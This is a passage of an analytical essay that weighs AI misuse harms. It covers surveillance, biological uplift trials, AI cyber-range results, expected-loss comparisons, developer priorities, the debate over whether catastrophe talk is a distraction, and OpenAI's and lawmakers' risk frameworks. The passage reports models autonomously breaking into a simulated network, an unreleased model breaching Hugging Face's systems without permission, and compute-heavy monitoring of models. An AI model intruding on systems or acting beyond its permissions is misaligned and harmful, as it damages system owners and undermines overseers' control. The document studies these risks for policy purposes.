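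An agency might also not check. Carlini asks whether people in power would care about wrongly flagging one person in a few thousand. He mentions a father who photographed his child for a doctor. Google's software misread the photographs, and the company reported him to the police. If a government mainly wants its critics to keep quiet, false alarms may help, because people who can't tell what will get them flagged have reason to say less. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist, argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that better accuracy wouldn't solve the problem, because a prediction about a person describes how people like him behave on average, and he may be an exception.

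He thinks the answer is strict legal controls like those governments placed on nuclear energy. The law does look like a better remedy than model design, because it applies to every supplier, including those that would never refuse, and to agencies that run their own models. It has also worked before, with wiretaps and GPS trackers. Bankston and Soltani limited their rule to location tracking but hoped it would be useful for other techniques. A model that reads messages for a thousandth of an analyst's wage would easily exceed their tenfold threshold.

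But courts can rule only on surveillance that people know about. Catch and Revoke became public within a week of the first known cable about it, and students could sue. A programme run by a few officials with a model might stay secret for years, because it would not need the analysts who might have exposed it. To make up for their absence, the law would have to require agencies to keep records of what they ask their models to do, and give someone outside the agency the power to read those records.

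## Catastrophes that few people could cause before

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass death or very large damage. A single biological attack could kill millions, and an attack on the networks that run hospitals or power stations could also do enormous damage. Fraud and surveillance, by contrast, do most of their damage by reaching very many people.

People who rank mass killing with AI help above both bomb recipes and cheap crime assume that most people who would like to kill on this scale lack the skill, and that language models may supply it. They also assume that even a small chance of so many deaths is worse than the steady losses from ordinary crime.

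### Skill and intent

Carlini has heard that a specialist in biology could probably already make a virus that could cause a pandemic. He thinks people are fairly safe from this because anyone with enough training to make one has also learned why nobody should. A model could enable people who want to make such a virus but never had the training.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 people have the skill and one person in a million would use it for mass murder. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.02. If a model extended the skill to 20 million people, the expected number would rise to 20, even if no one's intent changed. That is a thousandfold increase in capable attackers, compared with the 40% increase in attacks that a chatbot caused in the bomb example. These attackers would still need materials, equipment and time.

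Biologists disagree about how much a lack of skill protects against misuse. According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill more than knowledge. Much of that skill is "tacit knowledge", which people get from practice and can't easily get from reading. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, an organisation that tries to prevent biological disasters, argue that security experts rely on this barrier too much. They think basic laboratory skills could be enough for some kinds of misuse.

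If they are right, the world has been safe so far mainly because so few people want to cause such a catastrophe. That is alarming, but it also weakens the case against language models, because lowering an already low barrier enables fewer additional people to cause one.

### Biology on paper

The first trials of whether chatbots help with biological attacks tested only planning. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND had 36 people plan attacks, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Compared with the internet-only plans, those made with one of the two chatbots were slightly worse and those made with the other were slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The chatbots also refused some requests.

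OpenAI's trial the same year had 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher, but these differences weren't statistically significant either.

Newer models have done better. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that novices with Claude wrote somewhat better plans than novices without it, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Later that year, Anthropic found that PhD biologists scored 1.97 times as high on a virus task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Anthropic was testing its own products both times, and it has a commercial reason to play down their dangers and perhaps another to make them sound powerful.

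Independent results on computer-based tasks are more striking. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on eight sets of problems that took up to 13 hours, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models beat experts with only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't using them as well as they could have.

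AISI found that models make a non-expert almost five times more likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Writing such a plan is still far from carrying it out.

### Biology in the laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could outperform 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into successful laboratory work.

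*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of this. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble steps in reconstructing a virus. They received materials and safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous biology.

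Four people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People with models became somewhat less confident in them between the second week and the eighth, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they added nothing. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

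The result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 27% of people with models would finish. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, with a median of 40%.

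The novices failed partly because they lacked practical skill, but some also used the wrong materials or method. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the tasks. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that most had failed in the practical work. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the practical work could have been as high as 41%.

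The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore less reassuring about current models, but the finding doesn't show how many novices would succeed now. Correct advice only gets a person as far as the practical work, and more than half of the 29 failed after reaching that stage. The forecasters, who answered before this analysis came out, expected only 7% of people with models to finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

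Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Most are so far from success that even a large improvement leaves them short, whereas a trained biologist who lacks one specialty might need only a little help. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without, a significant difference, although none of their plans was fully workable. Experts will therefore probably become dangerous with a model's help before novices do. But experts are few, and they have had the training that Carlini relies on to deter people. Help for novices would come later but add many more possible attackers.

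### Breaking into a network for $168

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a model can attempt the whole attack by itself on a simulated network. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest such network it has built. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from a security firm, and Britain's NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

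Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate of three in four would succeed in all twelve only about 3% of the time. Progress was also very fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over an easier AISI network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

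The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what the public can do with these models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. Real defenders might have noticed the intrusion and shut it down. The AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 were noisy enough to detect easily.

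Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports limits. In its challenges on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest category, "Elite".

Safeguards are reassuring only while models this capable stay under their developers' control. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models at hacking, and AISI later found that the gap had narrowed. It warned that the narrowing doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability. If one does, a test with safeguards off will fairly describe what the public can do.

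When a model can attack a network for $168, the cost-lowering argument and the argument from catastrophe start to overlap. Suppose a skilled hacker who charges $100 an hour would need four weeks to break into a similar network, for a total of $16,000. A criminal group with $1 million could attack about 60 networks by hiring hackers and nearly 6,000 by running a model, so for this group the model makes an old crime cheaper. Someone with $200, no hacking skill and no criminal contacts couldn't have attacked even one network before, so the same fall in price gives her a new ability.

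Scale can also create an ability that nobody had before. A country can cope when hackers shut down one hospital, because ambulances can go to another. Shutting down several hundred on the same night would cause a different kind of emergency. Few groups have ever had enough skilled staff to try. Zero Energy doesn't show that a model could carry out such an attack, since real hospitals differ from one another and from a simulated company.

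OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in this category. They fit the second condition better than the first, given how GPT-6 Astra did on the "Elite" challenges.

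### Comparing deaths with dollars

To compare a disaster that has never happened with fraud that happens every day, we need a common unit. Suppose fraud costs $20 billion a year, which is close to what Americans reported losing to online crime in 2025, and count every $10 million as equal to one life. The fraud is then as bad as 2,000 deaths a year. A disaster that would kill 10 million people causes the same expected loss if its chance of happening in any year is 1 in 5,000:

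10,000,000 deaths × 1/5,000 = 2,000 deaths a year

If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the disaster is five times as bad as the fraud. If it is 1 in 50,000, the fraud is ten times as bad as the disaster. Changing the other assumptions moves the break-even point a long way too:

| Assumption | Fraud, counted in lives | Yearly chance at which the disaster is equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
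| AI causes only a tenth of the fraud | 200 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Worldwide fraud is ten times as large | 20,000 | 1 in 500 |
| A life counts as $2 million | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The disaster kills 100,000 people | 2,000 | 1 in 50 |
| The disaster kills 1 billion people | 2,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

A comparison of AI's effects should count only the fraud and the chance of disaster that AI adds (its counterfactual uplift). It should also cover the same population for both, because comparing American fraud with deaths worldwide overstates the relative harm of the disaster.

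The dollar value of a life is disputed. Figures around $10 million per life come largely from how much extra pay people demand for slightly riskier jobs. This is evidence of how workers in rich countries value small risks, but it may not apply to the deaths of 10 million people. The same method gives lower figures in poor countries, and few people would accept that a pandemic matters less if it kills the poor.

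Fraud also transfers money to the thief rather than destroying it, so society as a whole is not $20 billion poorer. But the sum leaves out the victims' shame and fear, the time everyone else spends guarding against fraud, and the suicides of some people who lose their savings. A disaster would also do harm beyond the deaths it caused. Critics of the exchange rate can therefore argue that the comparison overstates or understates fraud's harm relative to a disaster's.

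The chance of disaster is even harder to estimate. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

If such an outbreak would kill 10 million people on average, the median answer implies 30,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 2,000 for fraud, while the low end of the range implies 500. If it would kill 100,000, even the high end implies only 1,000. Informed people can therefore agree about everything else in the comparison and still rank the two harms differently.

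These forecasts overstate the risk from AI misuse because they also cover accidental laboratory leaks and attacks without AI. Parry and colleagues also asked a question that comes closer to measuring AI's share. They had the forecasters imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices with models finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without. The median forecast for a large outbreak then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The extra 0.4 percentage points would match the fraud if the average outbreak killed 500,000 people. But that trial is hypothetical, and the real one lowered the median to 0.2%.

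Experience can't narrow the range much. If the yearly chance were 1 in 5,000, a century would pass without the disaster about 98% of the time, so decades of safety are almost equally likely whether the chance is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about such estimates.

The calculation also gives a disaster more weight if someone imagines it killing more people. Raising the death toll from 10 million to 1 billion lowers the necessary chance from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500,000, and nobody can tell by intuition whether a risk is above or below 1 in 500,000. This is a good reason not to rely on the multiplication alone, but it doesn't justify treating the chance as zero. Anyone who ignores a disaster that would kill 10 million is also guessing, in their case that the chance is well below 1 in 5,000.

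Crimes that AI makes cheaper may also contribute to catastrophe. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that cyberattacks, disinformation, job losses and other harms from AI could make one another worse until they add up to a catastrophe. For example, people who had learned to distrust every message might ignore real warnings during an epidemic. On this view, counting fraud as $20 billion a year leaves out some of its harm.

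Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, and he sets aside the ways AI could help defenders. He uses "catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and ordinary harms would have to grow enormously to reach that. He mentions the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. About 170 attacks of that size would equal one year of the fraud in the comparison.

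### When a tool becomes a weapon

Carlini doesn't like blaming software for what people do with it. Criminals can develop attacks with the same debuggers that programmers use to find faults in code, but he would never restrict access to debuggers or hammers. He does think people should be barred from enriching uranium in their garages. Uranium is "just a tool" too, but it can do so much harm that almost everyone accepts the restriction. He asks where language models belong between hammers and uranium. In November 2025 they still felt like tools to him, but he thought it would be irresponsible to say he would never class them with weapons.

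The debugger is a less convincing comparison after Zero Energy. A debugger is useful only to someone who already knows how to attack a program, whereas the Astra models found their own way into the network and built or repaired their own tools. Uranium is also an imperfect comparison, because hardly anyone needs enriched uranium at home, but hundreds of millions of people use language models for ordinary work. Security staff also need a model that can find flaws so they can fix them. Developers can restrict a few subjects and leave the rest alone, roughly as the filters on dangerous biology do.

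Sceptics reply that these catastrophes are speculative. Carlini quotes the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who write that people working on AI safety start from a concern about "fake scenarios", while those working on current harms start from civil and human rights. Narayanan and Kapoor once wrote that the "bugbear of existential risk" shouldn't distract from more immediate harms. According to Carlini, Kapoor has since said publicly that he regrets the wording.

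The sceptics are right that nobody is known to have caused mass death with a language model's help, and the best laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices. Their objection is strongest against biological scenarios in which an untrained person follows a chatbot's instructions and succeeds at the first attempt. It is much weaker against hacking. Although a break-in is not itself a catastrophe, a model has already carried out an entire one in a realistic test.

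Carlini accepts that people shouldn't work on the more speculative risks if models stopped improving soon. He would give those risks much more attention if models could do any human task within two years, and he doesn't know which future to expect.

He suggests deciding in advance what evidence would change one's mind. For example, he supports publishing open-weight models as long as they can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. A rule like this lets a sceptic and a worried person agree on what to do without first agreeing on the odds. But it needs timely measurements, because a published open-weight model can't be recalled if a later trial shows it was dangerous. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by November other researchers were finding that newer models had stopped making some of the mistakes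 that held the novices back.

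## How to set priorities among the three kinds of harm

Comparing expected losses shows which harm is worse for the world, but an organisation choosing what to work on also has to consider how much of each harm it could prevent. A bank can do almost nothing to prevent an engineered pandemic, so it can plan next year's security budget without knowing how likely one is. An AI developer needs at least a rough estimate of that likelihood, because it can do something about both pandemics and fraud.

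### Five criteria

The size of a harm and its probability together give the expected loss, and both should count only what AI adds. It also matters how much other people are already doing, since the first investigator on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. Some effort doesn't help at all, like training a model to refuse requests for a "phishing email" when criminals can just ask for an email. Finally, some organisations are much better placed to act than others. A rough formula combines all five:

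harm prevented = size × probability × share of the risk that the effort removes

The share of effort each kind of harm should get depends on what others are doing, whether effort helps, and who is making it. Suppose fraud and a biological disaster each cause an expected loss equal to 2,000 deaths a year, and a developer, a bank and a legislature each have $10 million to spend. The shares in this table are invented.

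| Who spends the $10 million | If spent on fraud | If spent on the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Removes 0.1%, worth 2 lives a year | Removes 1%, worth 20 lives a year |
| Bank | Removes 1%, worth 20 lives a year | Removes nothing |
| Legislature | Removes 0.5%, worth 10 lives a year | Removes 0.5%, worth 10 lives a year |

The developer should work on preventing the disaster, and the bank on preventing fraud, even if they agree about how bad each one is. The odds of a disaster don't affect the bank's choice, and the developer's would change only if the disaster were less than a tenth as likely as assumed. The legislature has the hardest choice, because any change in the odds would determine it. Informed forecasts of a large outbreak differ 200-fold, so even the developer can't be sure of its choice.

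The best choice also changes as the developer spends more. If its fifth $10 million would remove only another 0.05% of the disaster risk, saving an average of one life a year, that money would do more good spent on preventing fraud.

AI developers probably have more influence over catastrophes than over fraud. A fraudster can manage with an old or open-weight model, so a refusal from the newest model does little to stop him. Someone who needs the newest model's skill in biology or hacking can't switch so easily. A leading developer therefore has the most influence over misuse that only its own models make possible, and only while its lead lasts. A company whose models are a year behind has less reason to put catastrophe first.

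### Who should do what

The next table applies the criteria to the evidence in the earlier sections. The rankings are judgments, and some of them are close.

| Who acts | Low-end outputs | Cheap crime and surveillance | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developer | Second. Blocking sexual images of real people is cheap and works. Poems and bomb recipes need little more than existing refusals. | Third. Many requests look like ordinary work, and criminals can use other models. | First. Few others can restrict the most capable models. |
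| Legislator | Third. A few narrow bans cover most of the serious harm. | Joint first. Only law can restrain a government, and law can make companies pay for fraud they could have stopped. | Joint first. The order depends on the odds of a disaster. |
| Bank or police force | Third. Neither controls what a chatbot writes. | First. Banks can stop payments, and police can pursue gangs. | Second. Both can secure their own networks, and police can follow up suspicious purchases. |

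The developer's ranking is the most open to dispute. Refusals and account bans add cost and delay for criminals, as the study of cybercrime forums found, and a developer can see fraud in its logs that nobody else can, so a company might reasonably rank cheap crime above low-end outputs. But a company that runs an image generator inside a social network should deal with sexual images first. The number of images fell sharply when X restricted Grok's public account in January 2026, and few other safety measures achieve as much with so little work.

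The police could give bomb recipes a low priority and still give bombings a high one. They can't do much about a recipe, but they can act on a shopkeeper's report of an odd purchase or an AI developer's report of an alarming conversation.

Cheap crime and surveillance share a cause, but different people need to act against each. Banks have a strong incentive to prevent fraud where they have to refund it, as British banks and other payment firms did for about 61% of losses from authorised payments in 2025. Nobody has a similar financial incentive to prevent government surveillance, and the police can't be the main protection against it because they may be the ones carrying it out.

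A legislator who can't estimate the odds of catastrophe can look for measures that are useful whether or not one is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommend making society more resilient and treating the reduction of uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is better protected against both an ordinary ransomware gang and an attack on hundreds of hospitals at once. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience would do less against a virus that spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine, so people who expect such a virus have a reason to want restrictions on the models as well.

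### Does worry about one harm crowd out another?

So far, these choices have been about money. Many critics of talk about AI catastrophe think it also takes attention away from people who are suffering now and need it more.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender make this case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms that AI already contributes to, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, expanding surveillance, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argue that AI companies use talk of extinction to "misdirect regulatory attention". They cite the summer of 2023, when company executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender call "toothless".

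This argument combines two claims, that the catastrophes are imaginary and that talking about them helps companies avoid regulation. The claim about regulation could be true even if the danger is real, since a company can exaggerate a real danger for its own benefit. The claim that the danger is imaginary has become harder to defend. Hanna and Bender complained that outsiders couldn't test what OpenAI wrote about GPT-4, but a British government institute has since tested OpenAI's newer models and watched them take over a realistic network.

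Their list also doesn't support making bomb recipes and racist poems the priority again. It includes surveillance and fake sexual images, which are among the strongest examples of misuse that is already doing harm. Other items, such as software that helps employers underpay workers, may not involve misuse of a language model and would need attention under any ranking.

*Nature* published an editorial with a view similar to Hanna and Bender's, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial and notes that the subject had recently come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. Politicians have limited time, so it was reasonable to ask what they were neglecting.

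Carlini replies mainly on behalf of researchers. He accepts that if the number of safety researchers were fixed, there would be a good argument for making them choose. But he wants to recruit people who currently make models more capable, not people who study other harms. By his count, about 80% of the papers at the 2025 Conference on Language Models were about improving the models, while only 10% to 20% related to safety, depending on how generously he counted. On the stricter count, the safety share would double if one in eight of the papers on improving models had been about safety.

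He also argues that researchers aren't interchangeable. He works on computer security and says he doesn't know how to think about economics, so he wouldn't write useful papers about AI's effect on jobs. Moving him to another harm would waste much of his expertise. He adds that, for now, progress against any of these harms tends to help with the others.

The point about skills is convincing for someone with ten years' experience, but less so for a student who hasn't yet chosen a field. It doesn't apply to money, because a foundation can give the same grant to a fraud researcher or a virologist. Computer chips are just as easy to move. Carlini himself cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which reports that the Chinese technology company Baidu made employees working on drug discovery give up their chips so that it could build a chatbot. In that case one project did displace another, but the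 one that gained was a commercial product rather than work on catastrophes.

Carlini reports that Kapoor regrets having written that existential risk could "detract" from more immediate harms. This is notable because Kapoor's work with Narayanan is one of the main sources of the case for focusing on ordinary harms. But regretting the word doesn't commit him to thinking that catastrophes deserve more effort, since a person can believe that the two concerns don't compete for attention and still rank one far above the other.

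Even if every kind of harm got enough researchers and press coverage, a remedy for one can worsen another. Carlini mentions a proposal that every computer chip report its work to a government authority, so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous AI. This would give governments a powerful new means of surveillance. People who expect AI to kill everyone might accept that, but people who worry mainly about surveillance would see it as another case of the harm they want to prevent.

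### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim about distraction. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

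If headlines about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, those who read the headlines should have rated these harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the differences.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
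| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six differences suggests distraction, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce three or four significant results by chance, so they adjusted for the number of tests. After adjustment, the drop of 0.42 narrowly missed significance, and the only clearly significant difference in the table was the rise of 0.18.

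The headlines about existential harm raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the study as showing that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". But Hanna and Bender were mostly worried about regulators, while Hoes and Gilardi surveyed the public and didn't measure grants, researchers' time or laws. Participants could also rate both extinction and job losses an eight, whereas a legislator with time for one AI bill this session has to choose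 between them.

The experiments also measured reactions just after people had read five headlines, whereas politicians have heard about AI and extinction for years. And the study's categories don't match the three kinds of misuse very well. Existential risk meant mainly AI escaping human control. The immediate harms included misinformation and bias, but the study didn't measure concern about fraud separately. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

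A better test of displacement would track spending. Researchers could measure how foundation and government spending on AI-related fraud, discrimination and surveillance changed after 2023, when extinction became a mainstream subject, and compare that with the change in spending on similar problems that don't involve AI. A fall in the share going to present harms wouldn't be enough to show displacement if total funding had grown, because the critics claim that people working on those harms ended up with less than they would otherwise have had.

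### What OpenAI chose to track

Some institutions have written their priorities down. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which abilities the company tests for most closely and what it must do when a model reaches a dangerous level. OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk it creates meets five conditions:

- plausible, meaning that there is an identifiable way for AI to cause the harm
- measurable
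- severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage
- "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause the harm with the tools available in about 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people would feel the harm at once or couldn't prevent it in time

The "net new" condition can cover crimes that people could already commit by hand, because the definition includes outcomes that nobody could previously achieve "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A fraud that used to cost $20 per target and now costs 5 cents could qualify.

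The severity condition is much harder for fraud to meet. All the online crime that Americans reported in 2025 cost them about $21 billion, roughly a tenth of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean. Fraud would meet the condition only if it grew enormously or if OpenAI added up losses across many countries and years.

OpenAI's framework for severe harm treats hacking differently. Its "High" threshold for hacking covers models that remove bottlenecks to carrying out attacks at scale, and the dangers it lists include a larger number of attacks of existing kinds. This reflects the argument that AI can do severe harm by making existing crimes cheaper. The framework leaves out persuasion, though romance scams depend mostly on it.

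OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It still investigates misuse of its products and bans their use for political manipulation. Dropping the category is defensible if banks and email providers are better placed to stop fraud than a developer is. But they would also benefit from knowing how persuasive upcoming models will be, which a developer can measure before release.

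The framework doesn't track conventional explosives either, though it does track biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a lower tier for further research, even though it expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones. Its reasons include the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment. People also argue that materials are the bottleneck for pipe bombs, but the argument is much stronger for nuclear weapons, because shops sell the materials for a pipe bomb.

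Because the baseline is 2021, OpenAI can't point to rival chatbots to argue that its own models add no risk. It may still cite a rival's model as a reason to relax its safeguards if that model is similarly dangerous and was released without comparable ones. OpenAI must then say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Tracking an ability can delay training and take substantial computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, and separately disclosed that another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, a larger training run put on hold, and monitoring that uses about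 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Much of this was a response to the danger of models acting without permission, so not all of it was done to prevent misuse. Still, the framework would not have required a pause if Astra had been equally capable at fraud.

The framework was also out of date by then. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, eleven days after deciding that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI later confirmed Astra's Critical rating.

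### California's definition of catastrophe

A law is harder to change than a company's own framework, which the company can rewrite at any time. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after the governor vetoed a broader bill the year before. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk".

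AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, gives the definition. The model must materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
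- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that gives someone a pipe-bomb recipe does none of these, even if the bomb kills people. The law also exempts information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from somewhere "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained AI model that people can adapt to many tasks). A developer can therefore argue that the information was already available in a library book, but the law sensibly doesn't let it argue that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

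The exemption covers information that exists elsewhere, so it seems not to cover advice from a model that spends weeks working out why a particular experiment failed, because no website has that advice in a similar form. It is less clear whether the exemption applies once someone posts a chatbot's answer online. A developer might argue that it does from that day on, because the answer is then publicly accessible.

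The definition includes fraud, as "theft by false pretense", but hardly any real fraud would qualify. Scams in which workers paste ChatGPT's replies into their conversations wouldn't, because the workers provide human oversight. Even a fully automated fraud would have to take more than $1 billion in a single incident, which at $2,000 a victim means more than 500,000 people. Americans reported $893 million in AI-related losses in 2025, which would fall short even if a single incident had caused all of those losses.

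The definition doesn't include surveillance, and another exemption covers lawful activity by the federal government, so SB 53 covers little besides catastrophe. Even for catastrophic risks, its requirements are modest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, calls the approach "very light-touch". Developers have to explain whether and how they manage the risks but don't have to meet any particular standard. To answer opponents' concerns, legislators had dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and added the exemption for public information.

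A law can give a harm top priority and still protect people from it only weakly. SB 53 gives developers a reason to write an accurate report, but the report helps prevent catastrophes only if somebody reads it and acts on it. By contrast, a rule that makes banks refund fraud victims gives the banks a constant reason to stop fraud.

The law covers unreleased models by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, but the breach at Hugging Face shows that a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it.

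Legislators also recognised that the computing threshold might leave out dangerous models. The law says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

### New York, Brussels and London

New York's RAISE Act also applies only to large developers of the most advanced models, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Faster reporting would help most during an attack, when other companies could check whether the same method works on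 their systems.

The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation here means persuasion and deception aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. The code therefore covers a version of the subject that OpenAI had dropped three months earlier, although a scam against one person would be too small to count.

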